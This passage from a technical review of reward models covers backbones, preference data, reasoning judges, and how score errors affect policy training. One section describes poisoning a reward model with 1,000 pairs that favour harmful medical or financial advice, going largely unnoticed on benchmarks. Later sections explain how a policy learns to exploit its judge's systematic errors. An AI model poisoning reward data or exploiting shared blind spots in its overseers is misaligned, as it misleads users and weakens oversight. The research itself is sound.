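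Factuality depends heavily on model size in both families. Scores rise by 22 points from the smallest Qwen model to the largest and by 24 points for Llama, although every model was trained on the same preference pairs. About 40% of the pairs involve requests for information, so some of the facts may have come from the preference data. But the smaller models either learned fewer of these facts or had less knowledge from pretraining to build on.

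Extra preference data did not make different backbones equally good. When Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained other model families on their curated pairs, Qwen2.5 7B reached only 67.2 on RewardBench 2, against 78.1 for Gemma 2 9B. Malik and colleagues had obtained 73.3 from Qwen2.5 7B with far fewer pairs, half a point above their Llama 8B. When both models were trained on the curated pairs, Qwen scored 17 points below Llama. Training settings probably explain some of this gap, since Malik and colleagues chose the best of several runs, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that enough good preference data makes the backbone unimportant.

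The reward models also failed to acquire some of the labelling models' knowledge. A single judge combining all the language models used for annotation scored 89.6 on questions with objectively correct answers, compared with 83.4 for the Llama 8B reward model. The reward model scored slightly higher on human preferences.

### Reversing a preference with 1,000 pairs

Much smaller datasets can also change a reward model drastically. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained each of the two 8B Skywork models for one pass on 1,000 further pairs about either medicine or personal finance. In every pair, the chosen answer was plausible but harmful and the rejected one was sound. In one example, about a toddler's first seizure with a fever, the chosen answer says there is usually no need to rush to hospital, while the rejected one says a doctor should see her that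 day.

The researchers trained a control version on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer answer in each pair marked as chosen. They then tested all the models on 799 new pairs, written by a different language model and covering eight subjects, including law, sport and home safety.

| Training | Harmful answer scored higher, Llama 8B (%) | Harmful answer scored higher, Qwen 8B (%) |
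|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Politeness, medical | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| Harmful, medical | 87.6 | 91.5 |
| Harmful, financial | 97.6 | 95.7 |

(The paper also gives 95.5% for the Llama model trained on financial pairs, but its results for the eight subjects average 97.6%.)

The models remained fairly good at everything else. Their RewardBench 2 averages fell by 3.1 to 5.3 points, so someone who checked only the average could easily miss the change. They lost 7 to 12 points on that benchmark's safety questions but did not reverse their preferences, which suggests that they had learned to favour a certain kind of bad advice rather than harm in general.

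The hidden states show how so few pairs could do this. A scalar head's score can be written as

r = |w| · |h| · cos α

where |w| and |h| are the lengths of the head's weight vector and the hidden state, and α is the angle between them. In the original Llama model, |w| is about 0.99 and |h| about 145. The average cosine was 0.209 for sound answers and −0.049 for harmful ones, which gives scores of about 30 and −7. After training on the harmful medical pairs, the cosines were almost exactly 0 for sound answers and 0.018 for harmful ones, so the scores were about 0 and 2.6. The head itself had turned by less than half a degree. Nearly all the change was in the backbone's hidden states.

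The politeness pairs also cut the average gap between the two kinds of answer from 37 points to 3, but sound answers usually stayed ahead. Puri and Prakash conclude that any narrow training shrinks the gap and that only harmful pairs then reverse the order. They haven't shown that the gap must shrink before the order can reverse.

Compared with this, inherited values look hard to change. Christian and colleagues estimated that it takes around 100,000 general preference pairs to reduce the difference between Llama and Gemma in how they rank words about agency and communion. Both experiments used low-rank adaptation with a rank of 32. But all of Puri and Prakash's pairs opposed the preference they wanted to change, while few general pairs bear on these values. A fairer comparison would use 1,000 pairs in which the preferred answer always stresses family and the rejected one, equally good, stresses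 independence. The values might well change just as fast with those pairs.

The preference that Puri and Prakash reversed also didn't come from pretraining alone. They found that the underlying language models assigned the harmful answer a higher likelihood per token in 22% to 25% of pairs. The reward models never scored the harmful answer higher, so reward training probably strengthened the preference for sound advice.

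The two backbones reacted somewhat differently. After financial training, Qwen scored the harmful answer higher in 51% of pairs of answers to open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, while Llama did so in 37%. Qwen also lost slightly more on safety. These differences are weak evidence about pretraining, because most configurations were run only once and both reward models came from the same developer.

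The experiment supports the claim that preference data can override what a reward model favours, but not that it can fill gaps in knowledge, because both models could already tell sound advice from harmful advice in every test pair. Training on 1,000 examples taught them to reverse their scoring. This reversal may have spread from medicine to law and sport because the backbone already represented bad advice similarly across subjects.

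### Sampling several judgements

More computation at judging time could help a reward model use knowledge that it has but otherwise fails to apply. DeepSeek-GRM, the generative reward model that writes its own criteria and scores each answer from 1 to 10, can judge the same case many times. Liu, Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on example judgements, leaving out wrong verdicts and cases that were too easy. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the model scored the best answer highest and −1 otherwise.

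To judge a case, the model samples k sets of criteria and critiques, with the answers in a random order each time. The final score for answer i is the sum

Sᵢ* = Sᵢ,₁ + Sᵢ,₂ + … + Sᵢ,ₖ

where Sᵢ,ⱼ is its score in judgement j. Suppose three judgements give one answer 7, 6 and 9 and another 8, 7 and 4. The second answer wins two of the three comparisons, but the first wins overall by 22 to 19. Summing lets a strong objection in one judgement outweigh slight preferences in the others.

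Some judgements are poor, so the researchers trained a second reward model, with a scalar head, to predict whether each judgement is correct. In the filtered version, only the half of the judgements that this model rates highest count towards the sum.

The average over four benchmarks rose from 67.9 with one sampled judgement to 71.0 with 32 and 72.8 with the filter. Most of the gain from plain voting was on general preferences. Accuracy on RMB, which tests helpfulness and harmlessness, rose from 64.4 to 69.7. Accuracy on questions with checkable answers rose much less, as the next table shows. The last column gives results for a reward model with a scalar head, built on the same Gemma backbone.

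| Test | One judgement | 32 judgements | 32, filtered | Scalar head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 64.8 | 65.5 | 68.1 | 68.8 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 55.6 | 56.0 | 56.9 | 56.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 68.8 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 73.2 |
| Python programs (MBPP+) | 50.1 | 49.9 | 50.8 | 68.8 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 59.8 | 61.0 | 70.4 | 66.0 |

Voting can remove random errors, but it reinforces consistent ones. If a judge has a 60% chance of judging a case correctly, the majority of 31 independent judgements will be right about 87% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority will be right only about 13% of the time. A judge that has learned a false claim will probably repeat it in most of its samples, so taking more samples won't help.

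The Python result in particular shows that written reasoning doesn't always bring out everything a backbone knows. DeepSeek-GRM did no better than guessing however many times it judged, while a scalar head on the same backbone was right 69% of the time. The filter's gains also come partly from a scalar model. When the researchers kept only the judgement that this model rated highest, the average over these five tests rose to 65.2, close to the scalar reward model's 66.7.

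### Matching the reasoning to the task

In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the kind of reasoning matters more than its length. Their model, Mix-GRM, learns from two types of example judgement. For a "breadth" example, they sample several critiques, merge their criteria and drop the rarest ones. For a "depth" example, they have a model solve the problem, then use its solution to judge the answers on a few criteria. Mix-GRM itself writes one judgement per case, so the repeated sampling happens only when preparing the training data.

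They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 9,000 such examples, then used reinforcement learning on 21,000 labelled comparisons. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks, separately for preference and correctness.

| Example judgements | Preference | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Breadth only | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Depth only | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Breadth for preference, depth for correctness | 72.6 | 78.7 |

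Considering more criteria made the model five points worse at judging correctness, presumably because a long list of qualities distracts it from whether the answer is right. Solving the problem first helped by only 1.3 points. Reinforcement learning helped more, raising the ordinary version's correctness score from 72.2 to 76.4.

Reasoning may still greatly reduce the need for preference data. With 30,000 training examples, Mix-GRM scored 91.8 on the original RewardBench and 82.7 on RM-Bench. Skywork's scalar model, also built on an 8B Qwen3 model, scored 93.7 and 82.6 after training on 26 million preference pairs. The comparison is rough, because the two papers report RM-Bench scores almost eight points apart for the same older Skywork model.

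Reasoning makes judging slower, which is a serious drawback when a policy needs millions of scores. The model in *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) writes out its reasoning only when it is uncertain, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines quick scores and written judgements in a single backbone.

### Recovering knowledge or supplying it

Reasoning can produce conclusions that appear nowhere in the pretraining text. If a backbone has stored a drug's dose per kilogram and the prompt gives the patient's weight, a judge can multiply the two and catch an answer that is ten times too high. Writing down related facts can also help the judge recall one it has stored. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models couldn't recall a quarter or more of their test facts without reasoning first, so reasoning could improve a judge's recall considerably. But if the dose per kilogram was never in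 the training text, the judge can only guess at it, and a longer critique gives it more space to justify the guess.

Results on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, fit this account. Liu, Zeng and colleagues list scores for OpenAI's o3-mini at different levels of reasoning effort and for their own reward model, which generates no text.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding |
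|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.4 | 83.3 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Skywork reward model, Llama 3.1 8B | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 |

More reasoning effort raised o3-mini's accuracy by 20 points on reasoning and 17 on coding, but by less than five on knowledge. The scalar model was ahead on knowledge without any written reasoning, so its lead came from its training.

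These results don't rule out a larger role for recall, because the tests don't record which facts each backbone had stored. To settle this, researchers could use Calderon and colleagues' method to sort facts into those a backbone can recall, those it has stored but can't recall, and those it never stored. They could then have a judge built on that backbone choose between right and wrong answers, with and without written reasoning. If reasoning only recovers knowledge, it should help with stored facts but not with the others.

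### Larger backbones

A larger backbone can hold more facts, but two results suggest that a smaller one can make up for its size in other ways. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that a 27-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-GRM scored 88.5 on RewardBench when it sampled 32 judgements, level with the 88.4 of a 671-billion-weight version that judged once. They conclude that extra sampling can outperform extra size. However, the larger model learned from only 50,000 example judgements, without reinforcement learning, while the smaller one had a far larger training set and reinforcement learning.

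Liu, Zeng and colleagues point out that their 1.7B model beats the earlier 70B reward model on average over seven benchmarks, by 75.2 to 73.8. On RewardBench 2, the small model leads in mathematics, by 72.7 to 69.9, but trails by 8 points on factuality and by 37 points on questions with several right answers. Better preference data made up for size in many respects, though not in factual knowledge. The team trained no backbone larger than Gemma 2 9B on its curated pairs, so it is unclear how much a 70B backbone would gain from them.

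### Merging in a specialist

Model merging offers a way to add specialist knowledge without collecting more preference pairs. In 2024, a method called DogeRM applied it to reward models by averaging a reward model's weights with those of a language model trained for a particular field, such as mathematics. In its simplest form,

θ_merged = (1 − λ) θ_reward + λ θ_specialist

where θ_reward and θ_specialist are corresponding weights in the two models and λ, between 0 and 1, is the specialist's share. The scalar head comes from the reward model alone, because the specialist has none. The two models need the same architecture and should descend from the same pretrained model, since otherwise corresponding weights may do unrelated jobs.

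Merging is attractive here because the specialist's knowledge comes from ordinary text in its field. But the head was trained on the reward model's original hidden states, and averaging the weights changes them. A large λ may bring in more knowledge but also change what the directions used by the head represent.

Experience with language models suggests that choosing λ takes trial and error. *Command A* (2025) merged several specialist models into one and found that giving a specialist more weight usually improved results in its field, but that the losses in other fields were much harder to predict. It also found no significant improvement from more complicated merging methods over plain averaging.

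Later work on reward models has mostly used merging for other purposes. *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (2025) combines text-based preferences with a model that can also read images, and uses 400 labelled examples to choose the merging settings. *UMM-RM* (2025) splits a reward model into several expert parts, trains them and merges them back into one, to leave the policy fewer quirks to exploit.

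Researchers could also use merging to test, with little compute, whether specialist text improves a reward model's judgement. They could merge a reward model built on Qwen2.5 7B with Qwen2.5-Math 7B and, as a control, merge the same reward model with a version of Qwen2.5 trained on an equal amount of text about something else. If only the first merge improved the reward model's scores on mathematics, the subject of the text would be the likely cause, because the preference data would be the same in both.

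## What happens when a policy is trained on incomplete scores

Better preference data, written reasoning and larger backbones close some, but not all, of the gaps in what a reward model can detect. The harm from a remaining gap depends on whether developers use the scores to pick answers or to train the policy.

### Picking one answer from sixteen

Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and best-of-N draws 16 independent answers. If the reward model always scores right answers above wrong ones, best-of-N returns a right answer whenever at least one of the 16 is right, which has a probability of 1 − 0.6¹⁶, or 99.97%.

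If the reward model can't detect correctness, and nothing it rewards is related to correctness, its pick is right 40% of the time, the same as the policy's first answer. It does worse if it rewards something more common in wrong answers. Suppose it rewards only a confident tone, which 30% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones have. Out of 100 answers, 12 are confident and right, and 36 are confident and wrong. A set of 16 almost always includes a confident answer, so the pick is right only 25% of the time.

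Weak detection of correctness helps a little. If being right adds 0.2 to an answer's score, and unrelated qualities spread the scores with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 16 answers is right about 49% of the time. With 1,000 answers, this rises only to about 56%.

Some systems keep sampling answers until a verifier, a model or program that checks them, accepts one. Suppose 40 of every 100 answers are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. It then accepts 36 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right 67% of the time, however many times the policy tries. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a similar limit in code. Wrong programs from weaker models passed the tests more often, so no amount of resampling could make a weak model match a sufficiently strong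 one. When wrong programs also carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 is a good predictor of its results in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had Tulu 8B SFT write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, which cover mathematics, code, reasoning, factual questions, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models then picked one answer per prompt. Their average results correlated at 0.87 with their benchmark scores, and the factuality domain was the best single predictor. The correlation was lower for PopQA, which includes many questions about little-known people and works, but PopQA results also correlated less with results on the other six tests.

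The researchers chose a fairly weak policy because stronger ones got most of their 16 answers right, leaving few wrong answers for the reward models to screen out. The 0.87 may therefore not hold for stronger policies.

### When the policy learns from the scores

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how errors in the scores affect reinforcement learning when a verifier gives each answer a 1 or a 0. Their key quantity is

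J = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

They analysed GRPO, a common training algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. If p is the policy's probability of giving a wrong answer, it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J / σ) p² (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, wrong answers die out, and a small J only makes this slower. When J is zero, training has no systematic effect on accuracy. When J is negative, wrong answers take over. The reward model that scores only confidence has a J of 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, so training on its scores would push the policy's accuracy below the initial 40%. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B on Python problems with artificial errors in the rewards, and accuracy rose or fell with the sign of J as predicted.

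Real tests that are too lenient also seem fairly harmless if they still favour correct programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that training with such tests did not increase the share of incorrect programs that passed.

A gap in knowledge is more dangerous than random error because it produces the same mistake every time. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy verifiers, points out that a policy can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. If a reward model's backbone associates the Boardwalk club with Blur instead of Oasis, J is −1 for that question, even if its average is well above zero. Training would then teach the policy to answer "Blur".

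How much damage such an error does also depends on how often the policy gives the wrong answer in the first place. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a simplified policy in which raising the probability of one answer doesn't directly raise that of similar ones. Training pushes an answer y up or down in proportion to

π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) is its score and V is the policy's average score. An overrated answer that the policy gives 60% of the time therefore gets 60 times the push of an equally overrated answer that it gives 1% of the time. Errors on answers the policy almost never gives hardly matter. Wrongly giving a mediocre answer a low score can even help, because it stops the policy from settling on that answer.

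Shang and colleagues also show that a policy can learn an easy quality at the expense of a hard one. They trained Qwen3 1.7B to obey two constraints at once and gave it half a point for each one it obeyed. When the model already obeyed one constraint much more often than the other, it sometimes learned only the easier one, but it learned both when it was rewarded for obeying them together. A reward model that detects good formatting easily and accuracy poorly might have a similar effect.

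For these reasons, a reward model's benchmark accuracy is a poor predictor of how much a policy will improve in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained four policies with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement was below 0.4 and sometimes negative, even with versions of accuracy that ignored some harmless errors. They measured improvement mainly with another reward model, ArmoRM, so their results can't show the effect of a gap that ArmoRM shares with the reward model used in training.

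### Accurate scores that barely differ

A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still teach slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, traced this to reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ across the answers that the policy is likely to give:

Var = E[ (r(x, y) − r̄(x))² ], with y drawn from the policy

Here r̄(x) is the average score for prompt x. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to Var^(−1/3). If every gap between scores shrinks to a tenth of its size, the variance falls to a hundredth of its value and the minimum time rises by a factor of about 4.6.

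To test this, the researchers trained a policy built on Pythia 2.8B with several reward models, using ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. Some reward models were trained on the policy's own answers and others on answers by other models. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing variances.

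| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | Accuracy on other models' answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Perfectly accurate, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM (true reward) | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

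The perfectly accurate reward model whose scores were squeezed close together improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate ones did. Early in training, one of the imperfect reward models even raised the true reward faster than ArmoRM did. After one pass over the prompts, improvement in the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation is partly a result of the design. Accuracy still matters in longer training, because the true reward levels off sooner under an imperfect reward model and may then fall. In best-of-N, only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always best.

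The same reasoning applies to a quality that a reward model detects only weakly. In the earlier case, being right adds 0.2 to the score and the policy is right 40% of the time, so correctness contributes a variance of 0.2² × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 0.01. If the answers are otherwise alike, the reward model ranks them perfectly but the policy learns slowly. An algorithm such as GRPO, which divides the scores by their standard deviation, may help.

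Answers also differ in length, tone and format. If those qualities add a variance of 1 to the scores, the total variance is large enough for the policy to learn quickly, but only about 1% of it comes from correctness. Rescaling the scores can't change that proportion. The policy's scores would rise quickly as its style improved, while its accuracy would hardly change.

### Matching the reward model to the policy

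Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning with the PPO algorithm. The policy was again Tulu 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. The prompts came from the Tulu preference set. The best-of-16 and post-PPO results in this table are averages over different sets of tests, so they aren't comparable with each other.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
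|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu backbone, Tulu pairs or both sets | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu backbone, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu backbone, Skywork pairs only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct backbone | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine reward models in the first row, a 19-point range in benchmark scores made almost no difference to the trained policy. The three built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best results with best-of-16, yet barely improved the policy. Lowering the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point didn't close the gap. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for reinforcement learning should come from the same lineage as the policy.

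However, this result doesn't show whether pretraining text matters, because the mismatched reward models and the policy shared a pretraining corpus and differed only in post-training. Low reward variance on Tulu's answers could explain the poor results, but the study didn't measure it.

Three reward models that share a backbone are also weak evidence for a general rule, and mismatched pairs of reward model and policy have worked well elsewhere. Fan and colleagues' Qwen-based reward model improved a Llama policy at mathematics about as much as one of the Skywork models did. *DRT* (2026), a study of reasoning about images and text, repeated a full training run with judges from different families and found that the policy's final accuracy hardly changed. However, those judges could compare answers with reference solutions, so they needed less knowledge of their own. When Razin and colleagues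 trained Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, the best reward model varied from policy to policy. That supports choosing a reward model to suit the policy, but not necessarily one from the same lineage.

### Mistakes that judge and policy share

A close match may also have a drawback. As with natural factual errors, a reward model may miss the policy's mistakes because its backbone has the same false associations, and this is more likely when both come from the same pretrained model. By Shang and colleagues' formula, training most strongly reinforces wrong answers that are frequent and score highly.

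The most direct evidence comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), in which 37 language models solved problems and checked one another's solutions. The paper measures a verifier's benefit as the percentage of accepted answers that are right minus the percentage of all answers that are right. In the earlier example, the benefit is 67 − 40 = 27 percentage points. If the verifier accepted 50% of wrong answers instead of 30%, the benefit would fall to about 15 points.

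For strong reasoning models, the benefit of verification was largest when the verifier came from another model family, smaller when it came from the same family, and smallest when a model checked its own work. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Verification helped least on factual questions, where checking an answer requires nearly the same knowledge as producing it.

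Another possible cause, besides shared blind spots, is that Qwen3 models already rechecked their work in 96% of their solutions, which left little for a second check by the same model to find. The model families also don't correspond to pretraining corpora. Lu and colleagues treated the pretrained and post-trained versions of a model as separate families, and the DeepSeek models they used are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further.

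Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found similar leniency when nine judges marked answers from 39 models without a reference answer. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the two models' actual accuracy was 41% and 51%, respectively. After controlling for accuracy, the researchers found that each judge's marks still correlated with how closely a model's mistakes resembled the judge's own, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

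Model family seems to explain only part of this resemblance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. This rate was only about 2 percentage points higher when the models came from the same company, but about 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, a shared company added 7 points and a shared architecture added 8.

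Judges from different companies also appear to make errors on many of the same items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that the average correlation between judges' errors on RewardBench 2 was 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for three of Google's Gemini models. Among smaller open models, errors were slightly less correlated within a family than across families on RewardBench 2, but clearly more correlated within a family on UltraFeedback. Some of the overlap between the leading models may come from wrong labels, since accurate judges would all appear to fail on a mislabelled item.

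Two further studies find an effect specific to judging one's own model. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked wrong answers to medical questions about images without knowing which model had written them. They were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, even after adjusting for each model's general leniency. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether a judge's traits can pass to a policy through the judge's scores alone. Average transfer on the paper's scale was about 0.015 when judge and policy were the same model, and 0.002, too little to distinguish from zero, when they came from different families. Both transfer effects are small, but the two studies suggest that a reward model matched to the policy could pass on inherited value preferences like those found in Llama and Gemma.

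The evidence that similar models share mistakes is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that a shared corpus causes them is weak. Most of these studies used prompted judges rather than trained reward models, and none compared models that differ only in their pretraining text. The backbones proposed for the drug-dose experiment could provide that comparison. Researchers would train two copies of a policy that had seen no medical text, one with a reward model that had also seen none and the other with a reward model pretrained on the full corpus, and compare the doses the two copies learned to give.

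Developers can meanwhile train with a matched reward model and check the policy with an unrelated one. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with small Qwen3 judges eventually earned very high scores from those judges, while gpt-oss-120b, a much larger judge from OpenAI, scored them lower and lower as training went on. The decline was worst when the small judge gave its verdict without reasoning first. However, the overlap between companies' models suggests that an outside judge will miss some of the same errors as the training judge.
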